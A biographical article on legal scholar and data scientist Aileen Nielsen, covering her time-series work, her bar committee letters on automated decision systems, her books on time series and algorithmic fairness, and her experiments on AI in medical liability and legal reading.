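# Aileen Nielsen's career in data science and legal scholarship

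## Physics, law and software work in New York, to 2020

Aileen Nielsen is an American lawyer, software engineer and legal scholar who studies how the law should treat artificial intelligence, often by running experiments. Her Harvard Law School faculty page lists her as a Visiting Assistant Professor of Law for 2025–2026, teaching privacy law and torts (the law of compensation for wrongful harm). She previously worked in law firms, physics laboratories and several New York technology companies.

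### Degrees and bar admission

Harvard lists Nielsen's degrees in anthropology, physics and law but not where she earned them. According to *Aileen Nielsen*, her speaker biography for the 2017 Python programming conference PyCon, her anthropology degree came from Princeton, her law degree from Yale and her physics degree from Columbia. PyData, a conference series for people who analyse data, had published the same list in 2016. Speakers normally write their own biographies, so both lists probably repeat the same statement by her. No reliable source gives the year of her law degree, though she must have held it by 2016.

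*Nielsen Aileen*, a profile from DataTalks.Club, an online community for data specialists, lists an A.B. (a bachelor of arts) from Princeton and describes her as "A.B.D. in Applied Physics at Columbia". A.B.D. stands for "all but dissertation", meaning that a student has completed everything a doctorate requires except the thesis. Her physics degree from Columbia may therefore be a master's, which American doctoral programmes often award along the way, but neither biography names the degree.

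Nielsen is also a member of the New York bar. Harvard gives no date for her admission.

### Law firms, laboratories and startups

Her biographies mention work in corporate law and physics research laboratories but give no employers or dates. According to her 2016 PyData biography, she worked at One Drop, a mobile health company, where she engineered products for managing diabetes.

Such products depend on time series, which are measurements recorded over time, such as a patient's daily blood sugar. A data scientist in a health company writes the code that gathers and cleans the records, looks for patterns and fits statistical models to predict what comes next. An engineer builds the results into something a patient can use. In a small startup, one person may well do both jobs.

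Most textbook methods, however, assume that measurements are evenly spaced, and patients do not measure themselves on schedule. Nielsen (2016) addressed this problem in a May talk, *Irregular Time Series and How To Whip Them*, with examples from health reporting, financial markets and parliamentary elections. Analysts commonly force the data onto an even grid or fill in the missing values, and she warned that this can distort the analysis. If an analyst closes a gap as though nothing were missing, all the later data shift in time, and so do the cycles that the analysis finds. She advised first studying how much data is missing, how uneven the gaps are, and whether they follow a pattern. In her abstract for the talk, she treated those patterns as a source of inference in their own right. For example, if a diabetic stops logging readings every weekend, the gaps themselves provide information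 about the patient.

Her main tool for finding cycles in such data was the Lomb–Scargle periodogram. The analyst calculates the values of a set of sine and cosine waves at the times of the measurements and puts them in a matrix A. If φ is the list of measurements, ordinary linear regression finds weights w such that φ ≈ Aw, using the formula w = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀφ. A large weight on a wave suggests a real cycle at that frequency. With evenly spaced data the method reduces to the discrete Fourier transform, the standard technique, but it also works on uneven data without filling in missing values. Nielsen demonstrated it on sunspot counts, which astronomers have recorded irregularly since at least the 1600s and whose period is known. Lomb–Scargle came closer to that period than a naive Fourier transform did.

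She was less confident about finding causes. Granger causality, a common test, checks whether past values of one series help to predict another, but irregular sampling violates its assumptions. She described a published correction that gives more total weight to stretches with many measurements but less to each point within them, because measurements taken close together are nearly the same. On her last slide, she conceded that the talk was misnamed and told the audience to be careful with their data.

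Nielsen joined Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, apparently later in 2016. She spent "a few months" on its data science team, according to PyData's 2017 biography *Aileen Nielsen*. Campaigns employ data scientists to estimate how likely each voter is to turn out and whom they favour, so that staff can decide where to send canvassers and advertising. There is no record of which part of this work Nielsen did. Such work drew harsh criticism after Clinton lost. Cook Political Report's *How Analytical Models Failed Clinton* (2016) described a contest between traditional pollsters and newly fashionable analysts, some of whom called themselves data scientists ("pretentiously in my opinion", the writer added). Pollsters were also struggling, because far fewer people now answered their calls.

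The following year, Nielsen took up the subject herself in a talk for beginners, *Pythonic Polling Analysis and Comments on 2016's Polling Surprises*. She promised to explain how pollsters design surveys and handle data that are "necessarily skewed", before turning to Brexit and the American election. By then she was working at One Drop again, engineering its diabetes products, according to the programme entry for *Time Series Analysis*, her tutorial of 17 May 2017.

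She moved on within months. According to PyData's *Aileen Nielsen*, in late 2017 she was at an early-stage New York startup that had "something to do with time series data and neural networks". A neural network is a model that learns patterns from examples by adjusting many internal weights. The biography doesn't name the company or its product. O'Reilly's *Aileen Nielsen* (2018), her speaker page for the Strata data conference in New York in September 2018, lists her affiliation as Skillman Consulting and also mentions the startup. It is unclear whether the two were the same business. The Strata page is unreliable for dates, because someone rewrote the biography after the event. A later version, O'Reilly's *Aileen Nielsen* (2018), has the same conference heading but mentions two technical books from 2019 and 2020 and a fellowship at ETH Zurich.

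### The Science and Law Committee

Alongside these jobs, Nielsen worked on legal policy in the Science and Law Committee of the New York City Bar Association, a voluntary society of lawyers. The association's description of the committee, *Science & Law Committee*, lists self-driving cars, virtual reality and over-the-counter birth control as sample projects. A 2015 committee event was about whether damage to an advanced prosthetic limb is personal injury or property damage. Nielsen was a member by 2016 and led a subcommittee on "scientifically-driven regulation - and deregulation". By late 2017 she chaired the committee.

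The association's president appoints committee chairs, according to New York City Bar Association's *Committee Chair*. Kiernan (2018), in *Why Our Committee Reports Matter*, a column written while he was the association's president, explained that chairs choose their members, usually from a list of applicants, and steer each draft through review by the committee, other interested committees and the association's staff. A committee can publish without unanimity. The president settles any conflict that persists and can decline to release a finished report. In the year to May 2017 the association approved 178 public statements of this kind, including letters to officials. New York City Bar Association's *Committee Reports and Member Best Practices*, a guide for members, suggests that committees also draft legislation, comment on regulations and hold public events.

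A letter that Nielsen signed as chair states the committee's position after others have vetted it, so her signature does not show how much of it she wrote or whether she agreed with every line.

### The letter to Governor Cuomo

On 14 May 2018 Nielsen and Laura Barbieri, who chaired the Education and the Law Committee, wrote to Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. New York City Bar Association's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Further Agenda Items* (2018) took its occasion from the State of the State, the annual address in which a governor sets out plans for the year. The committees' requests concerned the scoring of people in criminal cases, workers under the management of software, education, and a state policy on AI. (The letter prints Nielsen's e-mail address under both names, which may mean that she handled the correspondence, or may be a slip.)

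Much of this concerned what lawyers and officials were starting to call automated decision systems, software that scores, ranks or decides about people, for example in bail or hiring. The committees cited both supporters and critics of algorithms in criminal justice. The supporting article, by Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and Sandra González-Bailón, had a title which stated that even imperfect algorithms can improve the system. The critical articles covered the part that algorithms play in sending people to prison and "intelligent" policing. The dispute depends largely on what the algorithms are compared with. A flawed score may still be more consistent than a hurried judge, but a program that learns from past arrests can carry the bias of past policing into new cases, and defendants may have no way to inspect it.

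The cited articles on work covered software that screens job applicants, schedules shifts or manages gig workers, as well as Amazon's patents for wristbands that track employees. One article reported that "flexible" scheduling was putting retail workers under severe strain. The committees were more hopeful about education. They praised efforts by city and state education departments and their industry partners to expand career and technical education, and expected such courses to teach future workers skills that automation would make more valuable.

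The sections on courts and work rested on evidence that was thin by academic standards. Their notes cite only press articles and commentaries, including one from the Brookings Institution, a think tank. That is normal for a letter to a governor, who needs to know that a problem exists more than how large it is.

In 2019 Cuomo signed a law creating a temporary state commission to study how to regulate artificial intelligence, robotics and automation, according to a statement from the governor's office reported by the Lansing Star. The New York State Senate text of the bill gave the commission eleven members, five of them chosen by the governor, and a list of subjects that included employment, confidential information and weapons. The letter should not be credited with the law, which grew out of the successor to New York State Senate's *A8821* (2017), a bill from the 2017–2018 session that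 already provided for a temporary commission on regulating AI. In August 2023, a bill by Assemblymember Clyde Vanel for a similar commission was on its way to Governor Kathy Hochul, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *Governor's panel to decide what role AI will have in New York* (2023).

New York City separately passed Local Law 49 of 2018, which required a review of the automated decision systems that city government uses. In its *Letter to the Automated Decision Systems Task Force* (2019), the New York Civil Liberties Union called the city the first jurisdiction in the world to require a comprehensive review of this kind and urged the task force to let the public participate meaningfully.

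### Panels on smart contracts and bail

The committee also ran courses for practising lawyers. On 4 October 2018 it sponsored a morning course on smart contracts, which are programs on a network such as Ethereum that carry out the terms of an agreement automatically. The course covered how to draft them and when a court would enforce them (New York City Bar Association, 2018). Theodore Mlynar of the law firm Hogan Lovells spoke on their uses in industry, Jeanne Schroeder of Cardozo law school on regulation, and Stephen Obie of the law firm Jones Day on fraud.

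On 23 January 2019 the committee held a panel on a subject of the Cuomo letter. The panel's example was New Jersey, where judges deciding on bail consult an algorithm's estimate of the risk in releasing a defendant before trial. The National Lawyers Guild NYC Chapter's announcement, *Algorithm Use in Criminal Proceedings* (2019), promised speakers from the prosecution, the defence, the judiciary and programming, but did not say which speaker filled which role. Joseph Ferdenzi was a senior prosecutor in the office of the Queens District Attorney, and James Sattely was a New Jersey state judge. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University presumably spoke for the programmers, and Elizabeth Bernhardt of the law firm Cohen & Gresser and Vincent Southerland, also of New York University, presumably spoke for the defence. Marvin Lowenthal moderated, according to Cohen & Gresser's *Algorithm Use in Criminal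 Proceedings* (2019). The Criminal Courts Committee co-sponsored the panel, and the organisers listed the 2018 letter as further reading.

Both programmes list Nielsen as chair of the sponsoring committee but not as a speaker. Her conference talks are a better source for her opinions in these years, and PyVideo's *Speaker* page lists ten recordings. In *The law and ethics of data-driven artificial intelligence*, a talk from late 2017, she told programmers that the law had reached a "watershed moment". She argued that courts and officials had so far been readier to use algorithms than to rule on them, and that this would soon change. She pointed to the pressure on local governments to allow trials of self-driving cars, and to a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union for the right to investigate possible discrimination by algorithms in employment, lending and housing.

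In her 2018 talk *Be good (and don't be evil)*, Nielsen argued that analysts who want to be fair can easily write discriminatory code by accident. She proposed checks at each stage of the work, covering the input data, the processing, the choice of model, and the finished model. In the last check, the auditor treats the model as a "blackbox", varying its inputs and studying its outputs, because a model can pass all the earlier checks and still discriminate.

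Her chairmanship seems to have ended in 2020. Only RegHorizon's *Aileen Nielsen*, a biography from the time of her ETH fellowship, gives that date, but it misstates the title of her second book. DataTalks.Club still describes her as chair and as an employee of the startup, but its wording largely repeats the biographies of 2017.

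## Two technical books, 2019 and 2020

Nielsen published both books with O'Reilly Media, a commercial publisher in Sebastopol, California. Its readers are mostly working programmers, engineers and data analysts who want to learn a tool or method quickly, and its books contain a lot of code to copy and adapt. Three technical reviewers read the manuscript of *Practical Fairness*, but O'Reilly is not an academic press, and Nielsen called the book a practical manual, "not an academic treatise".

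### *Practical Time Series Analysis*

The first book, *Practical Time Series Analysis*, came out in October 2019 and runs to 497 pages. Nielsen wrote it for data scientists, software engineers and researchers, and O'Reilly grades its level as beginner to intermediate. She assumes some experience with the programming languages R and Python and switches freely between them.

The early chapters cover finding, cleaning, plotting, simulating and storing data. Nielsen then turns to statistical models. An autoregressive model predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the last few. A Kalman filter estimates a true state, such as a rocket's position, from noisy measurements and corrects the estimate with each new one. Both methods start from an assumption about the process that produced the data. In the ninth chapter, *Machine Learning for Time Series*, she drops that assumption and looks only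 for patterns that help with prediction. Later chapters apply the methods to flu, financial markets, government data and blood glucose, the last of which is close to her work at One Drop.

### Information from the future

A forecaster can use only information available when the forecast is due. Nielsen uses "lookahead" to mean any leak of later information into a model's data. A model with this leak does very well in tests on old data because its inputs already contain part of the answer, but it does badly in real use, when the future is unknown.

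The leak often starts with an innocent repair. In the book's second chapter, *Finding and Wrangling Time Series Data*, Nielsen took monthly US unemployment rates since 1948, deleted some of them, filled the gaps in five ways and compared the results with the true figures. In one version she deleted a tenth of the months at random. In another she deleted months of high unemployment. These were the mean squared errors (lower is better):

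| How she filled a gap | Uses later months? | Months missing at random | High months missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line between neighbours | Yes | 0.0017 | 0.0013 |
| Average of the months on either side | Yes | 0.0019 | 0.0017 |
| Smooth curve (spline) | Yes | 0.0021 | 0.0012 |
| Copy of the last known value | No | 0.0056 | 0.0052 |
| Average of the two months before | No | 0.0080 | 0.0030 |

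Every method that used later months to fill gaps beat every method that did not. Those methods suit someone who only wants a complete historical record, but they can mislead a forecaster. Suppose unemployment was 5.0% in February and 6.0% in April, and the March figure is missing. A straight line puts March at 5.5%. If the forecaster then tests how well a model predicts April from February and March, the model can calculate the answer as twice 5.5 minus 5.0, which is 6.0. Nobody could have filled the gap this way in March, because the April figure was not yet available.

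Smoothing a series can cause the same problem, and so can shifting a column of data in the wrong direction. An example earlier in the chapter appears to contain the second mistake. Nielsen wants to predict a charity member's donations from the number of emails the member opened the week before, but her code moves the donations down one row. A donation of 50 from the week of 8 January 2018 is then paired with the emails opened in the week of 15 January, so a model trained on that table would predict donations from emails opened afterwards.

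She warns that no statistical test reliably detects lookahead, because a leaky model and a very good one look much the same. She recommends running the whole process on a few rows and checking them by hand, as well as adding inputs slowly and distrusting any that improve the forecast for no clear reason. She also suggests introducing a leak on purpose, because the leaky model's accuracy gives a rough ceiling for what one without leaks could achieve.

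### From a conference tutorial to a second book

Nielsen was teaching the subject of her second book before the first one appeared. In the abstract for her 2018 PyData talk in London, *Be good (and don't be evil)*, she promised "existing tools" as well as advice. She expanded the material into *How to be fair*, a three-and-a-half-hour tutorial on 11 September 2018 at Strata, the data conference that O'Reilly ran with the software company Cloudera. Participants worked in Python or R on laptops they brought. She planned to start with relevant law, move on to choosing and processing data, then cover modelling and auditing, and finish with new research.

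The order of the book's chapters mostly follows that outline. She tried out more of the material on students in her Law and Tech course at ETH Zurich, and thanks them in the preface for their questions. The book was due in summer 2020, according to her conference biography, but came out that December, after what she described as the complications of writing during the pandemic.

*Practical Fairness* (2020) is about algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated systems treat people and groups justly, and how to measure and correct unfair treatment. In the preface, Nielsen complains that engineers had grown aware of the problem but did not know what to do about it. Academic papers and free software were plentiful, but beginners had no easy place to start. She gave half her royalties to the American Civil Liberties Union and half to Mercy for Animals, an animal protection group.

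Nielsen avoids philosophy and starts from questions that any society has to answer: who gets what, how we decide, and who decides who decides. She observes that software engineers rarely raise these questions in team meetings, though they help to answer them every day.

### Choosing data and correcting a model

In judging whether data are fair, Nielsen separates "fidelity", whether the data are true, from "provenance", whether someone obtained them fairly. A college that has mixed up its applicants' names and grades has a fidelity problem. If a psychiatrist sells a marketing firm the names of depressed patients, the list may be accurate, but the firm's data scientist still shouldn't use it.

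After collecting data, an engineer can correct for bias before, during or after training. Nielsen reports that many people consider correction before training the most flexible, because careless later users can do less damage with clean data. The crudest method, deleting a sensitive column such as race or sex, often fails because other columns, such as postcode, can stand in for it. She also teaches relabelling (changing some of the recorded outcomes) and several more mathematical methods.

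Sometimes the engineer can't touch the data. A licence may forbid changes, the data set may be too large, or colleagues may object to altering it on principle. In such cases Nielsen suggests changing the training itself. Training normally means adjusting a model to make its errors, or "loss", as small as possible. One method in the book, the prejudice remover, adds a penalty for unfairness. Lecture slides from Stanford break down what the model then has to minimise:

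loss + fairness penalty + penalty for large weights

The fairness penalty grows with the mutual information between predictions and group membership, a measure of how much a prediction reveals about a person's group. If it reveals nothing, the penalty is zero. Adversarial debiasing, another method in the same chapter, uses a second model, trained to predict each person's group from the first model's output. The engineer trains the first model until the second model's predictions are little better than chance.

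Correcting a model's output after training is meant for people who receive a finished model and cannot inspect or change it. Nielsen tells readers who find this situation far-fetched that "you have likely not worked in the real world for long enough". Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that many American states use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. An engineer who cannot change such a model can still change how its scores are used, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each group.

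### An illustration: reweighing a lender's data

One of the methods used before training is simple enough to work through by hand. Nielsen calls it "reweighting", but its name in AIF360, the open-source toolkit she uses in the book, is "reweighing". The figures below are invented for illustration.

A lender approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 42 of 100 in group B. The lender's rule never mentions the groups, but group B does much worse under it. Lawyers call this disparate impact: a rule or model that is neutral on its face produces markedly worse outcomes for one group. US agencies have a rule of thumb for spotting it, the "four-fifths" guideline, under which a group's success rate should be at least 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Here the ratio is 42/60, or 0.70, so the lender falls short. (The agencies wrote the guideline for hiring, and in lending it serves only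 as an analogy.)

If the lender trains a model on these records, the model will probably learn the same pattern. Reweighing leaves every record as it is but makes some count for more than others. Each case gets the weight

P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Of all applicants, 50% are in group A, 51% got a loan, and 30% are both in A and approved. The weight for an approved applicant in A is therefore 0.5 × 0.51 / 0.30 = 0.85.

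| Group and outcome | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 60 | 0.85 | 51 |
| A, rejected | 40 | 1.23 | 49 |
| B, approved | 42 | 1.21 | 51 |
| B, rejected | 58 | 0.84 | 49 |

Both groups now have a weighted approval rate of 51%. During training, a mistake about an approved applicant in B adds more to the loss than a mistake about an approved applicant in A, so the old pattern influences the model less.

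This balances the training data but does not guarantee that the finished model will approve both groups equally, because income or postcode may still carry some of the difference into its decisions. Nielsen therefore recommends measuring the difference in both the corrected data and the model's output.

The calculation also doesn't show whether the two groups should have equal approval rates. Suppose the 60 people approved in A and the 42 approved in B were exactly the applicants who would have repaid. Then everyone who deserved a loan got one, and the lender already met the standard that computer scientists call equality of opportunity. To approve 51 in each group, the lender would have to turn away nine good borrowers in A and lend to nine people in B who would default. Now suppose loan officers had turned down many good borrowers in B out of prejudice. In that case the records are wrong,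 and evening out the rates repairs some of the harm. The weights are the same in both cases because the formula doesn't include whether an applicant would repay.

### Choosing between definitions of fairness

Nielsen teaches methods for both standards, equal rates and equality of opportunity, but does not say which is better. She writes that no single metric can "fully encompass or guarantee fairness" and repeats the old warning that one gets what one measures. She also leaves open whether a team should set numerical targets or keep its goals vague so that it never stops trying to improve. In the preface, she likewise says that fairness has no one-size-fits-all solution.

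That is honest, but the lender's engineer can run the code in an afternoon and still not know which definition to apply. Nielsen wanted to stay out of politics and work on "cases of obvious injustice", where the definitions may well agree. The lender's case isn't obvious, so someone has to decide what the lender owes to whom.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and doubts the whole approach. He argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have only a hazy connection with what happens to people, and that judging the harm requires studying the organisation that uses it. This objection applies less to *Practical Fairness* as a whole than to its first six chapters, because Nielsen spends much of the second half on matters outside the model's statistics.

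### Audits, privacy, security and products

The seventh chapter, *Model Auditing for Fairness and Discrimination*, is about evaluating someone else's system as an outsider. The auditor can read the code in a white-box audit but can only run it in a black-box audit. Access to the code may help less than people expect, since even specialists struggle to explain how large neural networks reach their results. A black-box auditor can vary the inputs, as Nielsen had advised in her 2018 talk, or fit a simple "model of the model" to the results.

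In *Interpretable Models and Explainability Algorithms*, Nielsen turns from equality between groups to the problem of arbitrary decisions, which threaten everyone. She borrows the legal idea of due process, which includes rights to a sound procedure and a reasonable result, and asks engineers for systems that can meet both demands.

Privacy is harder to define, because data that seem anonymous may identify people later, when someone publishes another data set to compare them with. Nielsen also describes a puzzle in the European "right to be forgotten". A company can delete a person's record, but it may already have published averages that include that person. She also teaches membership attacks, in which an outsider works out from a model's behaviour whether a particular person's data were used to train it. With a medical model, that alone could reveal a diagnosis.

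*ML Models and Security* describes a case in which rotating photographs of skin lesions changed a model's classification of them as cancerous or not. Rotating a picture is legal and looks innocent. Nielsen says the chapter is not a security checklist, since it leaves out ordinary cybersecurity entirely.

She then turns to how models are used in products. Nielsen wants engineers to think about what others will do with their work, and mentions employees who protested against government contracts for immigration control or warfare. The protests succeeded at Google but were less successful at Amazon. The chapter also covers record keeping, "dark patterns" (designs that trick users into choices they would not otherwise make) and products that work better for privileged people.

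### Laws for machine learning

Although Nielsen wishes to avoid controversy, she opens the last chapter with the deliberately provocative claim that the law is the "ultimate arbiter" of which questions of fairness count in machine learning. She welcomes that role for the law because she thinks markets will not fill it. People say they value privacy, but in experiments they won't pay even small sums for it. Most buyers could not judge a product's fairness, and the people it hurts most may have little influence in its market, as with defendants scored by COMPAS, who are not its customers.

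This is a good argument for having laws, but a weaker one for treating them as the final word. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, applies the same body of law to algorithms and concludes that fairness "shouldn't stop at legal compliance", partly because existing law may miss some kinds of algorithmic discrimination. Law also changes with governments. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact rules a low priority. A lender with the figures above would then have faced less risk of federal enforcement, even though its applicants fared no better.

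The rest of the chapter surveys laws, and parts of it are out of date. Nielsen covers the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and the California Consumer Privacy Act, along with rules on health data, biometrics, facial recognition and chatbots. The book predates the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, and newer regulations under the California act. The board of the state's privacy agency voted 5–0 on 24 July 2025 to finalise regulations on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits, according to Metaverse Law's *CCPA Draft Regulations Sent for Final Approval* (2025).

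Her heading "Proposed US Laws for Algorithms" still applied in April 2026 to the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would make companies assess the effects of their automated decisions. That month, *The GDPR and the US Algorithmic Accountability Act* (Yazğan, 2026) examined whether the bill and the European regulation were adequate.

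## Experiments on law and AI at ETH Zurich

Nielsen next worked at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university known mainly for science and engineering. According to RegHorizon's undated biography, she was a Fellow in Law and Tech there and used her programming background for empirical and experimental research at the Center for Law and Economics. Alexander Stremitzer, a lawyer and economist who had left the University of California, Los Angeles, in about 2018, led her group. In *Irène Buvat and Ken Herrmann Talk with Alexander Stremitzer, Kevin Tobia, and Aileen Nielsen*, a November 2020 interview for *The Journal of Nuclear Medicine*, he said the group included lawyers, psychologists, philosophers "and even a physicist", presumably Nielsen.

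No source gives the date her fellowship began. She was in the group by the time of that interview, and probably by March 2020, when it ran a survey that she helped to analyse. In June 2023 *New Publication*, a notice from the Program on Economics & Privacy at George Mason University, called her a Ph.D. student at the center. No public record gives a thesis title, date or examiners, and Harvard does not list a doctorate among her degrees, so it is unclear whether she finished. By March 2024 she was at Harvard.

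Legal scholars traditionally work from statutes and past decisions, which are little help with a technology that has hardly reached the courts. Stremitzer told Buvat and Herrmann that there were few rulings on medical AI, so his group questioned the kind of people who sit on juries. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Building a Better Lawyer* that private legal work is also hard to observe, because attorney-client privilege keeps much of it secret. They reviewed research on the risk scores that judges use in criminal cases, the subject of Nielsen's 2019 committee panel. Some places had introduced a score alongside other reforms, which made it hard to tell what had changed the outcomes. An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher changes one thing and lets chance decide whom it affects.

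### Judging a physician who uses AI

In an American malpractice trial, the jury usually decides whether a physician met the standard of care, the conduct that tort law requires of a reasonable professional in the circumstances. Traditionally this meant doing what other physicians customarily do, though some states now apply a broader test of what a reasonable physician would do. In 2019 the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen warned that this preference for customary care could penalise physicians who follow unusual advice from an AI system. Yet these systems are valuable largely because they tailor treatment to the individual patient, which sometimes requires departing from custom.

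In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested the warning with a vignette experiment, in which people judge randomly assigned versions of a short story. Researchers can then trace differences in judgment to the details they varied. The team based its story on one that Price, Gerke and Cohen had already published, which left less room to tilt it towards a particular result.

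The 2,060 American adults who completed the survey in March 2020 matched the national population in age, race and sex. The researchers dropped about a third of them, nearly all for failing comprehension questions about the story, and analysed the other 1,356. The findings were the same when they included everyone.

In the story, a physician treats a woman with ovarian cancer at a hospital that routinely uses an approved system called Oncology-AI. The system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or five times as much. The physician accepts or rejects the advice, and in every version the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability.

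| AI's advice | Physician's response | Dose given | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepts | Standard | 5.77 |
| Unusual | Accepts | Unusual | 5.09 |
| Unusual | Rejects | Standard | 4.55 |
| Standard | Rejects | Unusual | 3.87 |

The two physicians who followed the AI received the highest ratings, so participants were not judging by customary care alone. Following the AI raised the average rating by 1.22 points at either dose, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points whether or not the AI agreed.

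Tobia and colleagues found a single peak in the ratings in every version, and 77% of participants rated both the AI and custom at or above the midpoint of an importance scale. If the same averages had come from two groups of participants, one that cared only about the AI and one that cared only about custom, the ratings should have clustered at two levels wherever the AI and custom conflicted.

A physician who wants to avoid liability has a clear reason to accept standard advice from an AI, since rejecting it lowered the physician's score by 1.90 points. When the advice was unusual, rejecting it in favour of the standard dose gave no protection and scored slightly worse than accepting it. Jurors might therefore treat an AI's recommendation as part of the standard of care before most physicians follow such recommendations. Participants showed the same pattern when judging what most physicians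 would have done, so it may also hold in states that still define the standard by custom. The researchers expected the AI's advice to have more influence as its use became more common.

Herrmann, a physician, concluded in the interview, "So if you do not follow an AI, you are screwed!" Stremitzer replied that a physician with strong reasons to think the AI wrong should still reject its advice, because without harm there is no liability. Nielsen worried about physicians rubber-stamping the software's recommendations. She also thought some of the liability might shift to the software's developers as physicians relied on it more.

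Tobia had trained in law, philosophy and experimental cognitive science, had been a member of Stremitzer's group, and by then taught at Georgetown. All three authors analyzed the data, with technical help from Henry Kim.

### Repeating the study, and its distance from a courtroom

The group repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024, adding German participants. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, including Nielsen, Tobia and Stremitzer, 2026) analyses answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians stood in for court-appointed medical experts, on whom German courts rely heavily because they have no malpractice juries.

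The Americans ranked the four decisions in the same order as in 2020, which the researchers take as evidence that the pattern lasts. But the AI's support now raised a rating by only 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier figure, and the benefit of the standard dose had more than halved, to 0.29 points. Since both effects shrank, the cause may be a difference in the survey (the wording of the question had changed) rather than a change in attitudes toward AI.

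German physicians were more lenient than the American public, by 0.67 points on average. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the physicians, like the public, weighed both the AI's advice and customary care, but the statistics support only the influence of the advice. Physicians rated accepting the advice above rejecting it. The test for an effect of the standard dose was not significant (p = 0.23), although with so few physicians it could easily have missed a modest effect.

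A survey rating differs greatly from a jury verdict. Each participant read a short scenario alone, whereas jurors would hear experts argue for and against the AI's advice, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together. Jurors must also decide whether the physician is liable, and it is unclear what rating corresponds to a finding of liability. Three of the four average ratings in 2020 were above the midpoint of the scale, so many participants might have cleared those physicians. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, although the two sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

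The story also involves only one cancer, one drug and a hospital that already uses the AI, so it cannot show whether a hospital would be safer without such a system. Details it leaves out may matter too. According to Penn State, a separate study with mock jurors by researchers from Penn State, Brown and Seton Hall found that perceived liability depended on how AI fitted into a clinician's workflow.

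### Helping law students read faster

*Building a Better Lawyer* began with a commercial tool from Thomson Reuters, which sells information and software to lawyers. The tool used an AI model to write one-sentence summaries of complaints, the documents that open lawsuits. As a by-product, the model scored each word of a complaint for its influence on the summary. The tool could show these scores as blue highlighting, darker for more influential words. Milda Norkute and colleagues had earlier found that the highlighting cut the time two legally trained employees needed to review a summary from 148 seconds to 83.

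Two people are too few to generalise from, so the ETH group and the company planned a larger test. Norkute led product and user-experience work at Thomson Reuters Labs in Zug, Switzerland, and Stavroula Skylaki directed applied AI research there. The company contributed the tool and their expertise. ETH paid for the experiment and hosted it on its servers, and a contract guaranteed the researchers' freedom to publish their findings. Nielsen was the corresponding author.

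Between January and April 2022, 206 students from nine American law schools took part online. Each read three complaints, about racial discrimination at work, a broken agreement between a company's owners, and abusive debt collection. While they could still see the text, the students answered detailed factual questions, then judged whether the plaintiff should win and explained why. They earned $20 regardless of speed or accuracy. Students were randomly assigned to see the summaries, the highlighting, both or neither.

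| AI help | Effect on time |
|---|---|
| None | 1,338 seconds on average |
| Highlighting only | 941 seconds, about 30% less |
| Summary only | No significant change |
| Both | Faster than no AI, slower than highlighting only |

Despite the gain in speed, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups, with averages ranging from 85.4% to 87.7%. The AI also had no detectable effect on how students judged the complaints, how much they wrote, or whether they scrolled to the end before giving an opinion.

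Nielsen and colleagues also conclude that too much AI can reduce the benefit, because students with both kinds of help were slower than those with highlighting alone. This finding is weaker because the difference misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The team also had not registered the comparisons of speed in advance.

It is unclear why highlighting worked. Students who had it did no better on the questions whose answers it marked, and their wrong answers followed the same pattern as other students'. Highlighting did not seem to make them overconfident, though only 68 students answered the question about confidence. The researchers suspect that students kept looking until they found the right passage, and that those with highlighting found it sooner. They would expect highlighting to improve accuracy under a strict deadline.

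The experiment tested only good AI output, because the team chose complaints whose summaries two attorneys had both rated ready to publish. The summaries of 58 out of 100 randomly selected complaints met that standard. Practising lawyers, who work under more time pressure and would use the tool every day, might also respond differently from students in a single session.

The journal version, *Building a better lawyer*, came out in December 2024, by which time the technology had advanced. The students had taken part before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and their AI could summarise a complaint but not draft a reply to one.

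By 2025 researchers were testing AI on whole legal tasks. Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and colleagues gave 127 upper-level law students six realistic tasks to complete with Vincent AI, a legal assistant that looks up sources before it answers, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. Both tools greatly increased productivity on five of the six tasks, by up to 140%, according to BABL AI's *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed*. By comparison, a student who finishes in 30% less time does about 42% more work per hour, though the two studies may not measure productivity the same way.

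Both tools also improved the quality of the work. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New results on AI and lawyer productivity* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on large language models (LLMs, AI systems that learn from text and write text in reply to a prompt) such as GPT-4. Far stronger models have since replaced o1-preview, so these figures may well understate what current tools can do.

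A later trial by Schwarcz addressed the fear that students who rely on AI will not learn to reason for themselves. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, students who used AI early in an assignment did better in the later stages, even after losing access to it.

### What personal data are worth

Nielsen also wrote on her own during the ETH years. In *Whose Data, Whose Value?* (2024), an essay that first appeared as a paper in 2023, she disputed the slogan that data is the new oil. One barrel of oil is much like another, but one person's data can be worth far more than another's. She argued that companies also differ greatly in what they can do with the same data, and that the law ignores both differences.

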